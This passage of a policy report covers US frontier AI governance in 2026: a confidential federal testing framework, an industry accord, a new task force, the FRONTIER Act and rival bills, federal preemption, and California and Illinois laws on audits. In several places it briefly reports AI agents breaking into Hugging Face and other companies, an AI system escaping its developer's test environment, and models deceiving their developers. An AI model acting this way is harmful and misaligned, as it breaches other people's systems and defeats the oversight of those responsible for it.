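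The Commerce Department may have lost less than it seemed to in June. In October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the voluntary reviews were taking place within the department and had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Curi's sources don't name CAISI, but it is the department's testing unit and probably conducts the reviews.

### A testing framework without a public text

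On 3 August the White House said the voluntary framework was final. It did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date companies would start, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). On 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still confidential and that nobody had said when it might be released. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists was still asking the government to publish criteria for trusted partners.

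Under the framework, neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. The public learned about the review of Astra, a new OpenAI model, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it and called the process "productive". His comments do not show whether the reviewers found anything, or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result.

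The framework's drafting is the most closed of the federal cases. No version of the framework is public, so outsiders can't compare texts as they can with the published order and its leaked draft.

### The case for speed, secrecy and voluntary terms

The administration's case rests on the race with China. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, argues that a rival's lead would bring its own dangers and that America can deal with the risks better by being first. Scott Kupor, another official working on AI policy, says that fixed rules would assume knowledge that will soon be out of date and would have unintended effects. The July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gives his argument some support. A law written in early 2026 to stop public releases of dangerous models would not have covered the attack, because it came from systems that OpenAI itself was running.

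But the same breach also weakens the case for the voluntary order. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the White House finished its framework only weeks after rogue agents broke into companies. A review that begins shortly before a model reaches its first partners would come too late to prevent harm that starts inside the developer's own systems. The breach also undercuts Sacks's argument that companies were already dealing with the problem by keeping dangerous models private.

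The Congressional Research Service lists other ways in which voluntary terms could fail: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the danger. It also briefly mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. If the government is willing to do that, the terms may be less voluntary than the order says, as Sacks warned. A critic could equally reply that the government is using a compulsory power anyway, without published rules for when it applies.

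The White House has said little about the secrecy and did not answer CBS News's repeated requests for comment. The best argument for a classified benchmark is probably that a published test would show attackers what the government looks for and let developers prepare their models for it. Companies may also share more if officials promise confidentiality, which the order requires. These reasons apply to the test questions and the models' secrets, but they don't explain why the public can't know the procedure or which companies have used it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights campaign group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper, a member of its staff, said the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

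*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, makes the more technical criticism that no outside expert can catch a mistake, because the director of the NSA both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations, since they already hold security clearances and have no financial stake in the result. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, who now get the most advanced models early without anyone outside knowing why they qualified. The paper acknowledges that an extra assessor would add time and expense, but its proposal answers the obvious objection to openness because the benchmark itself would stay secret.

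### The regulator that three executives opposed

After the May cancellation, Wiles, Bessent and other officials began meeting almost daily to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). One option, a self-regulatory organization, went further than anything in the June order. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported, citing two people who had seen it, that a draft order calling for such an organization had circulated inside the administration. A self-regulatory organization is a private, industry-funded body that sets rules for its members, like the one American stockbrokers have long had.

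The *Journal*'s September story probably describes the other half of this episode. Demis Hassabis, of Google's parent company Alphabet, had urged the White House to create an industry-funded body that would set standards and guard against harm from AI. Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went to Trump separately to oppose it because they feared that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would control it. Trump decided against the body, which frustrated some of his staff.

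The three men's worry was self-interested, since Musk and Zuckerberg both compete with those companies, but it had some merit. A regulator funded by the leading developers could write standards that they already meet and their rivals do not. But the draft would have created common rules and a regulator to apply them, and its failure left neither. One of the largest companies in the field strongly supported the idea, so this was not a case of the industry defeating the government.

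Officials who favoured oversight were angrier with Sacks than with anyone else. Some of them privately looked into his business interests to see whether he might profit from blocking regulation, according to United Daily News, whose summary does not include their findings. Others complained that chief executives kept taking their disagreements straight to Trump, which made it harder for the White House to settle on a policy.

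### The accord

On 29 September, technology executives at the White House signed a commitment to police themselves. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. According to the reports that Stan (2026) relays in *'This is a start'*, Zuckerberg had pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner for the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text. If the reports are right, Meta was the lead drafter of an accord that covers it.

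The accord relies on outside audits and direct reports to company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), which means that nobody can enforce it in court. Vice President JD Vance welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

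Kupor and other officials argue that audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law, which can rival those of ordinary government oversight. Those consequences are a real threat to a company that lies to investors about an audit. But securities law punishes deception, so a company could satisfy it by telling investors frankly that a model is dangerous, without making the public any safer.

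The accord also shows how much the options had narrowed since May, when officials were considering a mandatory review of new models. Four days before the signing, Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from Xi.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their documents, wherever the law allows. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) gives the order's number as 14434. Anyone tracing federal rules after that date has to search for both terms.

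Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Clayton that is supposed to bring together the government's scattered AI work. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in the technology industry. His three vice chairs are Kupor, who directs the federal government's personnel office; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes that Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. That firm backed the campaign against the RAISE Act.

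Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Wiles, Bessent, Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside. The May dispute therefore continues within one committee. Curi places Michael and Sacks among those wary of slowing development, and Bessent and Wiles among those who have encouraged some oversight.

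The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do about them. The deadline is 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement on 4 October, and Trump may extend it. Kupor has suggested that the Force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, though he says it is too early to know.

The Force's charter has already narrowed its options. Officials told the *Journal* that the Force will rely mainly on industry to manage risk. The charter asks it to review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and to recommend better federal responses "under existing authorities". Licensing, or a legal duty to submit models for testing, would probably need a new law, so these options could be excluded without anyone voting against them.

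The Force is supposed to hear from more people than the drafters of the June order did. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Kupor's first round of consultations covers the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, while the committee stays in close touch with the AI developers. The announcements don't say whether outsiders can read a draft before the report reaches Trump.

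The Justice Department has since created its own Super Intelligence Task Force, through a memorandum of 13 October that it announced on 5 November. The task force coordinates AI prosecutions and lawsuits and is the department's main contact with Clayton's Force, as ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* explains. It will also advise on proposed laws and regulations, but the memorandum limits that advice to proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", as quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

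## United States: Congress and the competing federal bills

A statute could give the federal government the compulsory powers that Trump's June order left out, but far more people can block a statute than an order. The sponsors and their staff control a bill's text until they introduce it. The bill then goes to one or more committees, whose chairs decide whether members meet to amend it. Party leaders decide whether the full House or Senate votes on it. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The president can veto a bill that passes both houses, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each.

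The main frontier AI bill, H.R. 9925 or the FRONTIER Act, is still in committee. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's legislative record, *US HB9925* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates it to June, probably because the sponsors released an earlier draft then. On the day it was introduced, the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for the parts within its jurisdiction, the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

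Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Semafor reported that by November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position on a joint committee.

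Sponsors partly choose their committees when they choose what to put in a bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns, which would give the Homeland Security Committee a strong claim to the bill. The FRONTIER Act gives a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce. It requires that Energy and Commerce, its Senate counterpart and the two Judiciary committees receive each emergency order, but not the House science committee, which shares jurisdiction over the bill. A select panel could combine all these proposals in one text, but the existing committee chairs would lose some control over each.

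### From 269 pages to 74

On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two colleagues from each party, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked for comments before introducing the bill, including in an opinion article quoted in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The public therefore had seven weeks to read a complete text, an opportunity it never had with the White House order.

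The bill they introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is 74 pages long and leaves out the draft's titles on workforce, cybersecurity and research. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the bill, guesses that those titles were included in the draft to win votes. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a further revision, but she has not released the full text, so the last column below relies on press reports.

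| | Discussion draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's revision, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duties | Over 10^26 operations and $50m yearly revenue | Over 10^26 operations | Not reported |
| Heavier duties | Over $500m yearly revenue | Large: over $50m revenue and at least $1bn AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5bn and at least $10bn | Not reported |
| Outside audits | Licensed auditor for large developers | Any competent auditor for large developers; licensed assessor as well for very large ones | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement |
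| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Expanded |
| Power to halt a model | None | Commerce Secretary | Not reported |
| State laws | Blocks laws on model development for three years | Blocks new duties on three subjects, with no end date | Stricter state laws survive |

Unlike the June draft, the July bill covers a company that trains a huge model before it sells anything. Such a company would have to report incidents and publish a report on each model. It would be exempt from the audits, however much it spent, because they apply only to large developers, which must meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. Officials could not correct this later, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even if better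 methods make dangerous models possible with less computation.

The June draft had one licensed auditor judge both whether a developer followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. The change to audits separated these questions, and only very large developers now face the second, as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, points out. Their assessor has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is as much a political judgement as a technical one. The developer chooses and pays the assessor's firm.

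Incident reporting became faster but in one respect narrower. The sponsors replaced California's 15-day deadline with the 72 hours that New York's legislators had won back from their governor. The July definition of an incident adds cases in which a model deceives its developer, but omits any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which the June definition included. A developer whose safeguards failed without causing harm or loss of control might therefore not have to report the failure.

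The July bill also has no section on whistleblowers, whom the June draft protected, and does not mention CAISI, the government's testing unit. The draft would have given CAISI a legal basis and $100 million a year for three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The July bill creates the Under Secretary in a single line among the definitions and authorizes no money for the post beyond registration fees. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another blog post, lists the duties that would fall to this official, from licensing auditors to reviewing every incident report.

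### The power to halt a model

The largest addition is an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, renewable on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, but no court could review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for ten years.

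The bill's definition of "imminent" limits the Secretary less than the word suggests. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of, for example, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Read literally, these definitions require only the risk to be present or impending, so the deaths could be years away.

The same section would also limit the government, by making its process the only means by which any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to the Commerce Department's export controls on Fable, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that the episode made a federal statute urgent. But the clause might not prevent similar controls,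 since an official could give another national security reason for them.

It is still unclear who proposed the power. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That incident was probably too recent to be the origin, because the section fills 16 pages, with its own hearings and appeals, and the printed bill is time-stamped 22 July. In the same release, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the draft but named none of them.

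The documents contain some clues about who drafted them. Both printed texts carry a file path with a folder called "OBERNO", so Obernolte's office was probably instructing the House's legal drafters. The July bill also shows signs of an intermediate version. It numbers its definitions, as the June draft did, but later sections cite them by letter. The letters match the order of the definitions, since "subsection (l)" would be the twelfth, which is "frontier model". Somebody had evidently prepared a lettered list, but the mismatch doesn't show whether that person worked for a sponsor or an outside group.

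### What the companies' drafts can and cannot explain

OpenAI was one of two companies with their own frameworks. On 2 June it proposed that Congress copy the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then preempt the states, an approach it called "reverse federalism". It also wanted a stronger CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that Sam Altman met congressional leaders that week. The June draft, which appeared on 4 June, took much the same approach. Its time stamp is 9:26 a.m. on 2 June, so the sponsors are very unlikely to have taken the idea from the published proposal, though they may have heard it privately before then.

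Anthropic wrote its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (5 November 2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the bill as an early draft based on a framework that Anthropic published in June. Under the framework, the rules would bind a company training very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research spending exceeded $1 billion.

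The draft closely resembles the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators must tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. The harm threshold is more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft preempts some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the same three subjects as in the July bill. Only Commerce can act against a model, and other agencies may not suspend one.

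The dates don't support the conclusion that Anthropic wrote the House bill. The House text was public more than three months before the law firm Baker Botts described Anthropic's, so if these clauses were copied, Anthropic could have taken them from the House bill. The harm threshold was already in the June draft, and Baker Botts traces some of Anthropic's language to California's laws.

The best evidence for Anthropic's influence is the spending test, which was in the company's June framework and appeared in the House text only in July, but the test could have come from other sources. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had defined AI research spending in a draft statute the year before, and New York's original RAISE Act counted spending on training. The two tests also differ. A start-up that spent $2 billion in a year and earned nothing would meet Anthropic's test but would not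 be a large developer under the House bill.

The two texts differ most over halting a model. Under one, the Commerce Secretary's order would bind a developer as soon as it was delivered, while under Anthropic's draft the department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval, as the government had already forced one of its models off the market. The requirement would also protect any developer from an official with a grudge. However, it could delay a halt, leaving the model in use while lawyers argued about a risk that must be near under both texts.

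### Options outside the FRONTIER Act

None of the House versions requires developers to submit models to the government for testing before release. A 2025 bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require this, with the Energy Department running the tests, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 framework includes a process for testing and verifying models, led by the standards agency NIST, and a ban on software meant to bypass safety controls.

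Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to report failures of critical safeguards, a duty that the House sponsors had cut. She also wants them to report unsafe recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Trahan's November revision also covers recursive self-improvement, but Crowell & Moring does not date Cantwell's framework, so it's hard to tell which came first.

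The most drastic bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a safety agency. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to enter secured systems without permission. OpenAI's agents had already shown the second ability in July, when they broke into Hugging Face. If a model has to meet every criterion, the ban applies to future systems, but if one or two are enough, it could cover models that companies already sell.

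Trahan left liability out of the FRONTIER Act but addresses it in a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have a similar bill in the Senate.

In November George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran launched a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members from both parties. They plan to help write bills and, after an AI incident, to tell Congress quickly what went wrong. The second role is newer, since members now depend largely on the companies' own reports. A caucus cannot amend or approve a bill, which may give the committee leaders who oppose a select panel less reason to object to it.

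### Preemption, from a moratorium to a floor

The dispute over state laws began with a much blunter proposal, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Republicans put into a budget bill in 2025. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the moratorium and asked for a national transparency standard instead. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

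Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The department set up its task force in January and, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), was the only agency to meet the order's March deadline. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so on 20 March the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) describes the preemption the White House sought as broad.

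The June draft was narrower. It left alone state laws on how people use AI and would have lapsed after three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI still publicly opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, had begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state that week.

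In July the sponsors narrowed the clause to three subjects but removed the time limit. The new wording is also ambiguous, because it stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that duties already in force are not new. The sponsors evidently meant to include those duties, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

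Trahan's November outline turns this ceiling into a floor. States would have to accept the federal minimum but could go beyond it.

The industry's best argument is that a company should not have to satisfy fifty versions of the same duty. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, cites laws that require age checks while restricting the personal data needed to carry them out. He also says small firms may leave states where compliance costs too much. These problems are real, but they arise mostly in consumer law. The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, few of which are small, and it expressly leaves age checks to the states.

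His association also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out. The estimate is for preempting state AI laws in general, so it is of little use in judging a clause that covers three subjects.

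Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, made the states' case on a panel with Schruers on 1 December. He argued that states acted because Congress had not, and that they can test different rules for Congress to copy. He also criticized the three-year ban in the June draft, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His objection applies even more strongly to the July bill, which has no end date. But according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he also said that Washington should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He thereby conceded to Washington much of what the July clause covers.

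The remaining disagreement is about trust in future Congresses. One strong national rule for catastrophic risk makes sense if Congress will keep it up to date, but otherwise a permanent ceiling would lock in the rules of 2026 while the models changed. On the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested a middle course, in which Congress would match the strongest state protections and leave the courts to resolve direct conflicts. A federal floor is closer to his proposal, but it gives companies less reason to accept audits because they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

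### What the November election changed

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. From January, Democrats will chair the committees, issue subpoenas and decide which bills get a vote.

The election's first visible effect on a bill's text was probably Trahan's floor, which she published 16 days later. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. She had needed a Republican partner to get a hearing in the old House, but in the new one she needs the Democrats who disliked her June draft. Campaigners had been pressing her for months, though, so the election may have helped them rather than changed her mind.

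Passing a law would be harder. Senate Democrats are four votes short of the 60 they need to end debate. To override a veto if every member voted, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has asked for a light national standard that displaces state laws, and a floor gives him almost none of that. If Trahan also keeps the July clause restricting the president's power over models, Trump will have a second reason to refuse to sign.

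Democrats also gained six governorships in the election, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, so states may pass more frontier AI laws while Congress debates. That would make a federal ceiling on state rules more valuable to the companies and harder for Democrats in Congress to grant. None of the three speakers on the December panel predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, and Trahan will have to introduce her version as a new bill.

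## California and Illinois: how state laws were drafted and redrafted

The state laws that Trahan's floor would protect all draw on SB 1047, a California bill that never took effect. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Its three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and a sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill, often helps write it, and campaigns for it.

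### SB 1047 and its veto

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to send safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

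The bill originally created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to oversee the developers. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. The company objected to the new office and to letting the state sue a developer over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. In August Wiener removed the division and restricted those lawsuits. He said publicly that he had accepted several, but not all, of Anthropic's proposals, so the company's role in these changes counts as established on the scale used for New York. A smaller board remained, and the California Legislature's text gave it the power to approve regulations before they took effect.

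Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Wiener had given up the office that would have supervised developers in return for qualified approval from one of them. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense industry lobbying campaign to defeat it. The concession also didn't commit Newsom to signing the bill, and his consent mattered most because California's legislators have not overridden a veto for decades.

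Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said the bill could give people a "false sense of security" because it left out smaller and cheaper models. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* summarizes his message as also objecting that the bill regulated models based on their size rather than the risks of how people used them. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three sponsors promised to keep working on legislation.

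### The working group

On the day of the veto, the Governor of California (2024) asked leading AI experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails", focusing on a scientific analysis of where frontier models were heading, what they could do and what risks they carried. He also promised to keep working with the legislature in its next session. The experts had no bill to amend and no power to introduce one, but the governor, who had commissioned their advice, could veto the next bill too.

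Three people led the group: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who was running the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace at the time. Li had argued against SB 1047 in *Fortune* the month before legislators sent it to Newsom. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 authors, many of them at Stanford.

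The group published a draft in March 2025. It asked legislators to consider four things, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025):

- making companies disclose risks and vulnerabilities,
- having an independent third party evaluate models,
- protecting whistleblowers, and
- assessing whether the government needs a system for learning about harmful models.

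Anyone could comment on the draft, and the group issued its final version on 17 June. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) describes it as a set of principles for "evidence-based" legislation, which the group drew from case studies. Public comment was unusually valuable at this stage because people could respond to the list of options before Wiener turned it into clauses. However, they could not comment on the definitions and penalties, which would be in the clauses.

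### From the report to SB 53

Wiener already had another bill under way, SB 53, which began with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that researchers could use. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0, according to Bennett's *Analysis of SB 53* (2025), written for the Assembly's privacy committee. On 8 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener expanded the bill to cover safety plans, incident reports and audits. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests the report may have given him the "green light".

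Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, two of the three groups behind SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, by which time Encode Justice called itself Encode. SB 53's third sponsor was the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The bill therefore had the same author as SB 1047 and most of the same outside allies, but different contents.

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the group's main recommendations and the signed version of SB 53.

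| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Working group, 2025 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Attorney general could sue over harm or imminent threats | Not a main recommendation | No new liability for harm |
| Outside audits | Yearly | Independent evaluation of models | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not a main recommendation | None |
| Published safety plans | Required | Disclosure of risks | Required for developers with over $500m yearly revenue |
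| Incident reports | 72 hours | Consider a reporting system | 15 days; 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost; 30% for later violations | No figure | $1m per violation |

Neither the liability provision nor the shutdown provision was in the bill that the Senate passed before the working group's final report came out, so Wiener, rather than the group, had left them out. He probably did so because Newsom had just vetoed a bill that contained both. The whistleblower protections were already in the version the Senate passed, so they did not originate with the group either.

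The group probably brought about the July expansion. Wiener had left the kinds of duty it recommended out of his bill, then added them soon after the recommendation. But all of them had also been in SB 1047. The experts gave him a reason to restore clauses he had written himself, and perhaps some confidence that Newsom would accept them this time.

The bill's July text required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor any material reasonably necessary for the work, and send the results to the attorney general. The auditor only had to decide whether a developer had followed its own safety plan. The audit requirement was gone by September. That month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained that the bill had changed since its last hearing "to address opposition concerns". The industry therefore probably prompted the deletion,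 though no named participant has said who asked for it.

According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, eight days after the last major amendments. Newsom signed the bill, which Anthropic endorsed, on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but that doesn't explain why he signed SB 53, which also starts at 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The important difference is what developers have to do. The California Legislature's *SB 53* mostly requires them to publish documents and send reports, and it exempts from the state's public records law incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and companies' assessments of the risks from models they use internally.

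### Illinois requires the audit

Representative Didech and Senator Edly-Allen, who wrote Illinois's SB 315, largely followed California's law, SB 53, including its $500 million revenue threshold. They added a yearly audit by an independent third party, a provision that California had dropped from SB 53 and New York had dropped from the RAISE Act.

The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The report also lists the auditor's conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report, while the developer must publish a summary. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes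 effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, opposed the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on 20 May 2026 that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or clear guidance, as Springfield Business Journal reported. The legislature passed the bill about a week later, unanimously in the House and nearly unanimously in the Senate, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

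The companies' support may have been decisive, because without it TechNet could have claimed to speak for the businesses the law would bind. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a fierce technology lobby "minus" the two companies. OpenAI also stood to benefit from another state law modeled on California's, because it was about to propose that Congress copy such laws and preempt the states.

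Linero was right, but about less than she claimed. An auditor can check fairly objectively whether a company ran the tests it promised to run. It is harder to judge whether those were the right tests. The FRONTIER Act leaves that judgment to licensed assessors, while SB 315 mostly avoids it by measuring a developer against the law's requirements and the developer's own published framework. The SB 315 audit will catch a company that breaks its promises, but one that promises very little and does it may well pass.

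### California registers the auditors

California did the reverse, regulating auditors before it required any frontier developer to hire one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on 1 July, shows why. It traces audit clauses through two years of California bills and finds four bills from which they were removed: SB 53, two on companion chatbots and one on AI in health care. Three of the four did not concern frontier safety, which makes it less likely that the working group played any part in the deletion from SB 53.

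The staff found a possible explanation in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations. The associations wrote that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. The staff concluded that the main obstacle was the missing framework rather than a lack of interest in audits. That reading may be too generous to the associations, which would have had reason to object to audits anyway, but it gave legislators a framework to build.

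Two bills supplied the framework for AI audits. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 set up a process for writing audit standards and recognizing especially capable auditors, which it called independent verification organizations. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 created a mandatory register of auditors. Fathom, a non-profit, sponsored SB 813, and its supporters included the Omidyar Network, the Alliance for Secure AI and Oakland Privacy. TechNet opposed the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. No frontier developer is listed among the bill's supporters or opponents.

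TechNet opposed SB 813, telling California's legislators that a state definition of good practice would add to a growing patchwork. It had just complained in Illinois about the lack of standards, but the standards it wanted were national. SB 813 would have created a seven-person commission to write the standards, and the Chamber objected that seven people could not master every field that uses AI.

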